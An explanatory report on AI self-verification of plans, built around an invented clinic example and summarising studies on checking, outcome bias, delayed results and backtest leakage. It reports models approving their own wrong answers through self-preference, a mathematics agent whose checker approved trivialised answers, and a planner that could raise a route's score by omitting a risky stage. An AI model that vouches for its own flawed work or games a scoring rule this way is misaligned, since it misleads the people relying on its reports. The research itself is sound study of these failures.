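# Can AI Models Check Their Own Plans? Self-Verification in Open-Ended Decisions

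## What does it mean for a model to check its own plan?

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text. It produces output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the user's request and on everything the model has written so far. The model writes a plan the same way it writes a letter or a recipe.

A model that writes word by word can still plan ahead. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced what happens inside the model as it writes rhyming verse. They found that it first comes up with possible rhyme words, then writes the line to end on one of them. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links these "reasoning systems" to better performance in mathematics, coding and science.

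In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask models for plans that break the goal into coherent steps and list the software tools to call, with a reason for each call. A plan for people to carry out also breaks the goal into steps, but it lists staff, money and dates instead of tool calls.

This report uses one invented example from here on. The managers of a group of clinics ask an AI assistant how to cut long waiting times. They are choosing between longer opening hours and a new booking system, and they will know the results after nine months. Within a minute, the assistant recommends longer hours and sets out the steps. One manager types, "Are you sure? Check this plan."

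### Asking the same model again

The manager's request goes to the same model that wrote the plan, and the plan is now part of the text the model has to continue. Researchers have tried several versions of this request.

The simplest asks for a verdict. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the prompt shows a model its own answer and asks whether that answer is correct, True or False. The researchers then read off the probability the model gives to the word "True", which they write as

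c = P(True | q, a)

where q is the question and a is the model's answer. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the probability the model divides between the two words falls on "True". It does not mean that nine in ten such answers are correct. To learn that, someone has to compare many scores with many known answers.

Checking a plan can also mean scoring it. *PilotRL* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to score a plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, on how clear and reasonable its steps are, and on consistent formatting. The correctness score is based on feedback from the environment after an agent has acted on the plan. The clinics have no such feedback on the first day, but if a manager sent the prompt anyway, the model would very likely still return a score.

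The model can also revise its work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments, for up to four rounds or until a stopping condition was met. With the models of that time, this raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue and code, but by at most 0.2 points on mathematics. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good, so it had nothing to revise.

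All of these are forms of self-verification, in which a model judges the quality or correctness of its own output without an outside source of truth. The last condition excludes much that people loosely call self-checking. For example, an assistant that writes code, runs tests and reads the failures is not self-verifying, because the tests supply the truth. It would be self-verifying if it only reread the code and declared it correct.

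*LUMOS* (2026) describes four possible outcomes of such a judgement for questions with known answers: the model may accept or reject a correct answer, and it may accept or reject a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance, which in planning means approving a bad plan. This is probably the most harmful outcome for the clinics, since a plan that passes review goes ahead. The researchers can classify a model's verdicts this way because they have the answers, but the managers do not. When the assistant replies that the plan is sound, the managers cannot tell whether it has accepted a good plan or a bad one.

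### Rules, facts and results

What a check can establish depends on what the checker compares the plan with.

A plan can be checked by a formal rule, much as code can be checked by tests, if somebody writes the whole problem in a formal language. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a program called VAL, which goes through a plan action by action and checks that each action's preconditions hold when it happens and that the final state meets the goal. Because the problems are small, a second program can compute the shortest possible plan, which shows whether a valid plan is longer than it needs to be.

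Checking a plan against known facts requires records of those facts. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates professional tasks, each with a hidden solution plan, and compares the key factual claims in that plan with the files in the task's workspace. The clinics could do much the same, for example by checking the staff files if the assistant's plan assumes that six nurses have agreed to evening shifts.

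Then there is the check against a future result, which in this case is whether waiting times fall. No file contains it yet.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts whole tasks in a similar way. Some are fully verifiable, because the input fixes the answer. Others are "ideally verifiable", which means roughly that a checker with the right supporting information can confirm an answer even when finding one is hard. The rest have no efficient checker. Real plans tend to combine these kinds of task. The clinics' budget must add up, which is a matter of rule; the nurses must exist, which is a matter of fact; and patients must end up waiting less. An assistant that reports having checked the plan may have carefully checked the arithmetic and the staff files without assessing whether patients will wait less.

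### Open-ended decisions

The managers' question is an open-ended decision, a choice with no complete list of options and no agreed test for a correct answer. The idea goes back at least to *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which contrasts two kinds of problem. In the first kind, such as finding checkmate in five moves, anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a solution works. The second kind, which the paper calls "wicked", includes deciding where to put a freeway or how to change a school curriculum. Nobody can prove that the planner of such a project has considered every solution. People judge the solutions as better or worse, and their judgments vary with their interests and values. No test can show conclusively whether a solution was right, either immediately or later, because its consequences keep spreading.

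*The wicked, wicked problems* criticizes the term, arguing that on some readings every societal problem is wicked and on others almost none is, and that Rittel and Webber relied on an outdated picture of science and engineering. The criticism is fair, but the definition of an open-ended decision uses only two properties from their list, and both are easy to look for. The clinics' choice has both. The managers named two options, but they could add others, such as text reminders or telephone consultations. And if waits shorten but the staff become exhausted, the managers may well disagree about whether the plan worked.

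People who train models face the same difficulty. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) notes that good answers to open-ended requests vary widely and that there is no unambiguous truth to check them against. It proposes giving the model two candidate responses and having it pick the better one, so that its choice can be checked against a marked answer. This narrows the question. The managers did something similar when they gave the assistant two options, and even a perfect choice between those two would not reveal that a third was better.

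Rittel and Webber also noticed that such problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the problem is solved, but a planner stops because time, money or patience has run out, or because the plan seems good enough. The assistant stopped when it had written a complete answer, which took less than a minute. Its answer is an early plan, meaning the first workable course of action proposed, before anyone has spent much on it or learned much from it. The clinics have hired nobody and signed nothing, so changing course costs them almost nothing today, but it will cost a good deal more in a few months.

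### Sound steps, wrong plan

Suppose the clinics plan to ask which staff can work evenings, draw up a rota, arrange reception and security cover, and then advertise the new hours. A reviewer goes through the plan line by line and correctly finds that every step is sound. The contracts allow evening work, the rota has no gaps, the budget covers the extra wages, and the advertising starts in good time.

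If patients wait mainly because the booking system leaves cancelled appointments unfilled, the clinics already have enough hours, and the evening sessions will lose appointments in the same way as the daytime ones. A reviewer would not find this mistake by rereading the rota, because the plan is wrong about why patients wait. Rittel and Webber made this point about street crime. Someone who attributes it to a shortage of police will plan to hire more, and no rule determines which explanation is correct. They also distinguished between whether a plan does its job efficiently and whether it is the right thing to do.

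Catching this kind of mistake requires whole-plan evaluation, which means judging a plan's aims, assumptions, interacting parts and alternatives together, as well as judging each step.

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between sound steps and a sound whole on a much simpler task. They gave three fairly small open models questions that require combining several facts, along with all the evidence needed. Human annotators examined 2,598 responses and found 145 in which every step had support but the response failed as a whole. For example, one model was asked which of two films had the director who was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, but answered *Please Give*. In 51 of the 145 cases, the model worked on something other than the question it was given, which is the failure closest to the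 clinics' trouble.

Chu and colleagues also tried automatic checkers on these responses. When set to flag no more than 5% of the reliable responses, checkers that compare claims with evidence caught at most 11% of the 145. A separate judge, which saw no evidence and considered only whether the reasoning pursued the question's target, caught two thirds of the 51. Asking about the target separately therefore seems to help. It is less clear how far this applies to plans, because the 145 cases are under 6% of all responses and each question stated its target plainly, whereas working out the clinics' target is part of the managers' task.

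In *PlanningBench* (2026), a collection of planning tasks that a program can mark, the model Hy3-Preview passed an average of 78.14% of the checks but passed every check on only 36.17% of tasks. Part of that difference arises because a plan with many requirements fails if it misses one, and a line-by-line reviewer could in principle find the one it missed. Sun and colleagues compared writing a complete plan in advance with choosing the next few actions after seeing the results of earlier ones. All 12 models they tested did worse at the complete plan. GPT-4o got 19.5% of complete plans right, against 57.6% for next actions. GPT-5, a stronger model, did almost as well on complete plans (74.5%) as on next actions (77.4%), though these tasks had reference solutions.

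### Good decisions and good outcomes

Nine months of results would only partly show whether the assistant's plan was good. Waiting times could fall because a mild winter kept people healthy, or rise because two doctors resigned. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a short text for managers, adds that people see the results only of the option they chose. If the clinics extend their hours, they will never see how the booking system would have affected waiting times.

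Decision researchers therefore separate the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) argued that information that arrives only after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was. They also showed that people find this principle hard to follow. Twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician went ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from -3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and -0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated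 the experiment with 692 people online, and outcomes again affected the ratings. Poker players use a disapproving term, "resulting", for the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026).

Outcomes have some value as evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a person judging a decision can use its outcome as a hint about what the decision-maker knew, if they have no better source. We can also estimate how likely success was from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, but the clinics are making only one.

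If a plan's quality depends on the decision itself rather than its outcome, someone can in principle judge it on the first day. The National Academies guide lists four criteria: whether the decision fits the facts, whether it fits the values of those making it, whether it is practical, and whether it leaves room to change course. The managers could apply these to the assistant's plan this afternoon. But the students in the surgery experiment could weigh the decision without waiting to see who lived because they knew the chance of death was 8%, whereas the managers haven't been told how likely longer hours are to shorten the wait. The assistant can estimate this and, if asked, review its estimate, but both the estimate and the review come from the same model that wrote the plan.

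## How well do models check their own work when a correct answer exists?

For some problems, a short program can mark an answer right or wrong in a fraction of a second. Self-verification should work best on these, because the rules are complete and the result doesn't take nine months to arrive. A model that misses its own mistakes here is unlikely to catch them in the clinics' plan. Catching them here would be weaker evidence that it can check the plan, since a model could apply written rules well and still be wrong about why patients wait.

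### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect a model to check better than it writes, because checking a solution often takes less work than finding one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve, while testing a proposed solution can take a single substitution. The gap is larger in graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points, some of them joined by lines, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each line once.

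Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that this argument applies to language models. The argument is about how many steps a correct procedure needs, and a model may not be following one. If the model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, checking may be no easier for it on problems that are easy to check in theory.

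For some problems, checking an answer is no easier than finding it, whoever does the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact, where confirming an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Easy checks are unusual even in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. Whether longer hours would shorten the clinics' waits is mainly a question of fact, so the managers should not count on checking being easier than answering.

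### The GPT-4 experiments

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their results are dated. They used four kinds of puzzle. The first was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and the second was graph colouring. The other two were planning problems written in STRIPS, a formal language in which every action has preconditions and effects, and a plan must lead from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, the plan must stack blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names for everything, so that "attack" might mean picking up a block.

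GPT-4 proposed an answer and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the process stopped. Otherwise, it received its criticism and all the earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a sound external checker, a program that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. For the planning puzzles, they used the plan-checking program VAL. In a third setup, they left out the criticism and repeated only the original question until the sound checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts.

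The first four columns of figures give the share of 100 problems solved. The last two come from a separate test and give GPT-4's error rates as a checker.

| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker says only right or wrong | Fresh attempts, sound checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
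| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-checking made GPT-4's results worse on three of the four puzzles and better on Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the results got worse because it rejected correct answers. It would find a correct colouring, reject it, and run out of rounds with a worse one. In their 2024 preprint, Stechly and colleagues examined GPT-4's criticisms of 100 correct colourings and found that 72 cited lines that were not in the graph.

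GPT-4 could often produce a correct answer within a few tries but could not reliably recognise one. A sound checker kept any correct answer GPT-4 found, and most of the improvement came from having more attempts. Detailed criticism added little, except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

The low false-acceptance rates in the table may overstate how well GPT-4 checks its own work, because only one of the five colourings it judged for each graph was its own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so a fair test has to use the generator's mistakes.

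Sound checkers also have limits, because someone has to write one for each kind of problem and can make mistakes. *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions that two problems were removed in July 2026 from a collection of open mathematics problems, each with its own checking program, because their programs did not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

### A more careful checking prompt

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later reported a much more favourable result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), using models from 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the model 16 solved examples and had it write a plan. They then restated the rules and asked it to go through the plan one action at a time, looking up the preconditions, verifying that they held, and writing down the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again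 with its earlier plans and criticisms in view, for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the final plans but gave the model no help along the way.

On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when each check was decided by a majority vote of five. A perfect checker in the same loop would have raised it to 91.5%. On delivery problems, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also each gained more than 20 percentage points on Blocksworld. The benefit was smaller on a difficult set of problems about moving a robot through rooms, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 43.5%, compared with 52.3% with a perfect checker.

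This disproves any general claim that models cannot improve plans by checking them. It contradicts the GPT-4 study less than it appears to from the headline numbers, because GPT-4 had also improved on Blocksworld, and the newer study changed the model, the examples and the prompts all at once. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini the older study's checking prompts, with the problems in ordinary English, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%. Having the model reason step by step raised the gain to about nine points.

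They also tested their checking prompt with parts removed, using problems with up to seven blocks. The full prompt, which had no solved examples of checking, raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Final accuracy was 74.4% without the rules, and 64.0% without the rules or the three-part procedure. The simplest version, which is the closest to what the clinics' manager typed, asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason it through, but no longer told it to verify each action. It raised accuracy from 56.1% to 57.5%.

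With the good prompt, the model worked through the same checks that VAL runs, which was possible because someone had written down every rule. The clinics' assistant could check a rota in the same way, but it has no list of the conditions that must hold for evening sessions to shorten the wait. Even in Blocksworld, most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model accepted, and it very rarely rejected a good one.

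### What an approval is worth

How much a false acceptance rate matters depends on how many plans were good to begin with. Suppose that 40 of every 100 plans are good, and that the checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It accepts 36 good plans and, out of the 60 bad ones, another 36. An accepted plan is then good 50% of the time, only slightly better than the 40% before any check. If false acceptance falls to 10%, only 6 bad plans get through, and 36 of the 42 accepted plans, or 86%, are good. In general,

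P(good | accepted) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

where p is the share of plans that are good, β is the share of good plans the checker accepts, and α is its false acceptance rate.

Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as this result minus p, which is 10 points in the first case and 46 in the second. Accepting more of the good plans would raise the gain far less. Even if the first checker accepted all 40, only 53% of the plans it accepted would be good. Its rejections are more reliable than its approvals, since 24 of the 28 plans it rejects are bad. The managers should therefore take rejections from a checker like this seriously but give its approvals little weight.

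*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for models that check mathematics. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If 40% of all answers were right, about 62% of the answers the first model accepted would be right, compared with about 95% for the second. The two models' rates come from different tests, and the second test used deliberately corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

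Rejecting a correct answer mainly wastes time if the system keeps generating answers until one passes. But the GPT-4 experiments stopped after 15 rounds, so wrong rejections lost some correct answers.

Approvals are least reliable when good answers are rare. If only 10 of 100 plans are good, even the checker with 10% false acceptance approves nine bad plans along with nine good ones. Something similar happened with Aletheia, a Google system for research mathematics. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes how one part of the system writes a solution and another checks it, repeating until the checker accepts a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. In December 2025, researchers ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still marked as open, and 212 responses came back as possibly correct.

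The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these answers. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 mathematically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones answered the question that Erdős had asked. The other 50 relied on a reading of the question that made the answer trivial. Aletheia's checker may still have been useful for narrowing down 700 very hard problems, but nobody could have relied on its approval alone.

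### Newer models and stronger solvers

*VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well 19 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. GPT-6 Astra came first, but no model's programs came close to matching the correct verdicts every time. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The models were not judging their own answers, so this was not a test of self-verification. Still, the results mean that the strongest current models cannot yet be relied on to write their own sound checkers, and that their errors in this task lean toward rejecting valid solutions.

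When models judge their own answers, they tend to err toward accepting them. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. Training Qwen models for reasoning made them better at solving problems, but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from checking. Checking answers from a different model family worked better than self-checking.

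A fairly innocent explanation for part of this is that reasoning models may already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, a reasoning model, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Such phrases are a crude measure of checking. Still, if a model has already caught the mistakes it can catch, a further check will find little. When the clinics' assistant tells the managers that its plan is sound, it may be repeating a judgment it made while writing the plan.

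### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why models miss their own errors: the checker has the same gaps in knowledge as the author, it works in the same context, and it favours its own output. Jin and colleagues tested all three on medical images. Six small open models answered questions about the images, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. That figure is probably high for models in general, since they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on everyday images.

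The researchers tested for missing knowledge by having a model retry questions it had got wrong, without showing it its first answers. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. If the clinics' assistant lacks the information that cancelled appointments go unfilled, rereading its plan will not supply it.

Context matters because the checker starts from a plausible answer and may simply accept it. The same experiment suggests that this is only part of the problem. Each check took place in a new conversation, so the earlier exchange could not have influenced it, and most of the errors remained even when the answer was hidden.

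The third reason is self-preference bias, a tendency to judge one's own output more favourably than others'. Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Lu and colleagues found that models also accepted more wrong answers from other models when the solutions resembled their own. Both results could occur without a model recognising its own work. A model that misreads an X-ray the same way when answering and when checking will accept its own wrong answer, so self-preference is hard to separate from missing knowledge.

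Repeating the check rarely corrects these errors. Jin and colleagues fed each verdict back to the model for five rounds. Depending on the question set, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong but accepted after the last round. At most 5.9% were corrected.

Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. The researchers had the model find the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then had a fresh copy check the image for that difference without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. For the clinics, the equivalent of looking at the image again would be asking how many appointments went unused last month. The answer would have to come from their records, so this would no longer be self-verification.

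### Many possible answers, fixed rules

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a task somewhat closer to planning, with many good answers but definite rules. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, for four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, none copied from existing versions. Each question in this test has an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that people can reach by thinking a little longer. In half the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for suitable trick questions that already existed.

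Three models graded the results, and a question failed if any of them gave it a failing mark. The original model was then told which questions had failed, explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It rose more when models found questions (28.9% to 60.2%) than when they invented them (17.2% to 28.1%), and models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest.

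Weatherhead and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the second chance rather than the reflection. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.36% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that random draws from the same mix would have matched 74.69% of the time, but the difference is too large to be chance. Just telling a model to replace the failed questions worked about as well as giving it its own keywords or instructions. Having it explain the fault worked better on average, though the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

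In one session, o4-mini picked a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading over a lake and wrote that it was not part of the test. The riddle is part of the test, and the model picked it again after reflecting. Models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini seems to have had this fact available but not used it when checking.

The grading was imperfect because all three graders were among the eight models tested, and they agreed only moderately with human graders. The models also knew which of their answers had failed, an advantage the clinics' assistant lacks. When a user asks it "Are you sure?", the assistant doesn't learn whether anything is wrong with its plan, let alone which part.

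## Why is a plan harder to check when its results take months?

A program can check a plan for stacking blocks as soon as a model has written it. Checking the clinics' plan takes longer because shorter waits are a delayed outcome, a result that becomes known only long after the decision, if at all.

The managers can still check the plan today, but only against a proxy, something they can measure now in place of the outcome that matters. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, lists several proxies for judging an idea before anyone has tried it. A model can score the idea for novelty and feasibility, predict whether reviewers would accept it, or check whether published evidence supports its claims. The clinics' managers could likewise check whether the plan looks sensible, whether their board would approve it and whether the staff files support it, but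 they still wouldn't know whether waits will fall.

The delay also limits how often anyone can learn from a mistake. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each puzzle and got a verdict after each one. The clinics would need more than 11 years to make 15 attempts at nine months each.

### Results that stay hidden

Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, points out that the outcomes of strategic choices are often private or censored as well as late. An outcome is private when the people judging the plan cannot see it. The clinics will know whether waits fell, but the company that developed their assistant probably won't, so it cannot use the result to judge the advice. An outcome is censored when observation stops too early. If the clinics merge with a hospital after five months, they will never know what nine months of longer hours would have done.

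Missing results are most misleading when failures go missing more often than successes. If managers write to the company only when their plans worked, the assistant's record will look better than it is.

### Options nobody tried

Because the clinics will see the result of only one option, they face what researchers call the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. The lender can count the approved loans that went bad, but it can't tell how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine called verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test for a disease only to patients they select, they can misjudge how accurate other tests are.

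One partial remedy, published by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017 and described in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), uses disagreement between decision-makers. If two loan officers see similar applicants and one is more lenient, the lenient officer's loans give some information about the people the strict officer refused. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* deals with automated trading in digital tokens, where the trader can keep watching a token's price after declining to buy it. The clinics cannot observe the results of a booking system they never installed. They could learn something by trying it at one site while the others extend their hours, though the sites may differ in other ways.

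### Luck, and how many decisions it takes

A single result is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because it also depends on luck and on the people carrying out the plan. *IdeaScientist* notes that trying an idea gives more direct evidence of its value, but that the result depends on both the idea's quality and the skill of whoever tries it.

Luck should roughly even out over many decisions, so the managers could in principle judge the assistant by its record. The record would have to be very long. Suppose one judge of plans is right 60% of the time and another is right 70% of the time. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases each needs before a test can tell them apart:

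n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.6 and 0.7, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between equally good judges to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The formula gives about 356 decisions for each judge, assuming they judge separate sets. One group of clinics making such decisions one after another, at nine months each, would need 267 years to supply 356. If both judges assessed the same decisions, about 356 could be enough for both, and fewer might be enough if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

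Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, so telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,471 decisions per judge. Missing results raise the number further. If 30% never arrive, each judge has to start with about 509 decisions to end up with 356. Hickey and colleagues warn that this simple correction works only when results go missing at random.

Estimating one assistant's accuracy takes fewer cases, but still more than most managers will have. The margin of error is at most about 1/√n for n decisions, or 22 percentage points after 20 decisions. An assistant that was right 13 times out of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy between 43% and 87%.

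### Conditions that change in the meantime

These calculations assume that a judge's chance of being right stays the same while the results come in, but over several years it probably won't, because wages and demand for appointments change. The assistant's developer may also replace the underlying model before the first result arrives, so the record would describe a model that the clinics no longer use.

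A plan can also change the conditions it depends on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions that affect what people do next, when the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases it accepted. For example, clinics that add evening appointments to shorten waits might attract patients who used to go elsewhere. The clinics would then treat more people, but the waits would stay the same. An estimate based on last year's patients could be reasonable on the day of the decision and wrong by the ninth month.

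### Why past cases mislead

One way to avoid the delay is to test a model on decisions whose results are already known. In this kind of test, called a backtest, the tester gives the model only what people knew at some past date, asks for a prediction and compares it with what happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) regard waiting for new results as the ideal test, but accept that it can take months or years. They warn that a backtest can let the model see the answer, which they call leakage.

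A model tested on past events may already know what happened. Developers publish a cutoff date after which a model supposedly has no knowledge, but this date is unreliable. GPT-4o gave its own cutoff as October 2023 and said it knew of no specific meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that the two had met on November 15. The researchers acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

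Leakage can also come from a search engine. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking probably reflected what people found interesting later, even though the pages themselves may have been old.

Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 used a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. Simple yes-or-no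 classifiers answered over 80% of the questions in one such set correctly.

Clinics are probably more likely to publish case studies of changes that worked than changes that failed. If a developer tested the clinics' assistant on these case studies, it could score well by approving every plan, even if it couldn't recognise a bad one.

A test with no leakage can still reward luck when many answers depend on the same event. A model tested on political questions might answer all of them as if one party will win the next election. If the party wins, this model will probably beat a more careful one that allowed for both results. Testers who compare many models and pick the top scorer are therefore likely to overestimate it.

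Paleka and colleagues show that leakage could have inflated the scores in earlier studies, not that it did. They suggest using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date, and treating a model's release date as its knowledge cutoff. Both fixes reduce the number of usable cases, which is a serious problem when a comparison needs hundreds.

### RouteCast

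Manchuliantsau designed a system called RouteCast for decisions whose results come late. Language models propose several routes to a goal and help gather date-stamped evidence about them. Fixed code then ranks the routes, so a model cannot change the ranking by arguing for one of them. The ranking is later scored against actual outcomes. Until then it is a forecast that the code cannot verify, but anyone can see how it was produced, and nobody can secretly revise it afterwards.

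In its full form, RouteCast divides a route into stages. Each stage gets a starting probability of success, usually from a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases whose results supply a starting estimate. Supporting evidence can raise this probability by up to half, and contrary evidence can cut it by up to half. The code then calculates the expected value of the route, which for two stages is

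EV = −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂V)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the stages, p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of success, and V is the value of reaching the goal. The second cost counts only if the first stage succeeds, because otherwise the company can stop. With costs of 10 and 20, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and a goal worth 200, the route is worth 54.

If the model leaves out the second stage, the same formula gives 150. In internal testing, Manchuliantsau found that deleting a risky stage can raise a route's score, because the formula doesn't count the cost or risk of failure of an unlisted stage. So with the arithmetic fixed, a model can still influence the result through the stages it includes.

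The pilot test, which Manchuliantsau published in July 2026, used 26 start-ups that the investor Y Combinator had backed between 2012 and 2014. He reconstructed what was publicly known about each at the time and removed names, web addresses and investors. The main analysis excluded five companies with mixed outcomes. Of the remaining 21, six had succeeded and 15 had not. He fixed RouteCast's scores before matching them with the outcomes. He compared RouteCast with a simple scoring rule and with a language model acting as a judge, which he ran once with the companies' identities hidden and once with them visible.

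The results below use a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast, scoring all the information on a company together | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple scoring rule | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| Model as judge, identities hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
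| Model as judge, identities visible | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

RouteCast ranked the success above the failure in 68 of the 90 possible pairs, but with so few companies, this could still be luck. The intervals for RouteCast, the simple rule and the blind judge all include 0.5, so the pilot does not show that any of them beats guessing. RouteCast gave its highest score to a company that failed, and it ranked one of the two strongest successes, a local delivery business, above only three of the failures.

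Only the judge that could see identities had an interval above 0.5, and the margin was small. It may have recognised companies that later became famous, although the pilot did not test whether its lead over the blind judge could be due to chance. Hiding names may not have prevented recognition. The table of cases flags recognition for four of the six successes but only two of the 15 failures, as expected if success makes a company easier to recognise.

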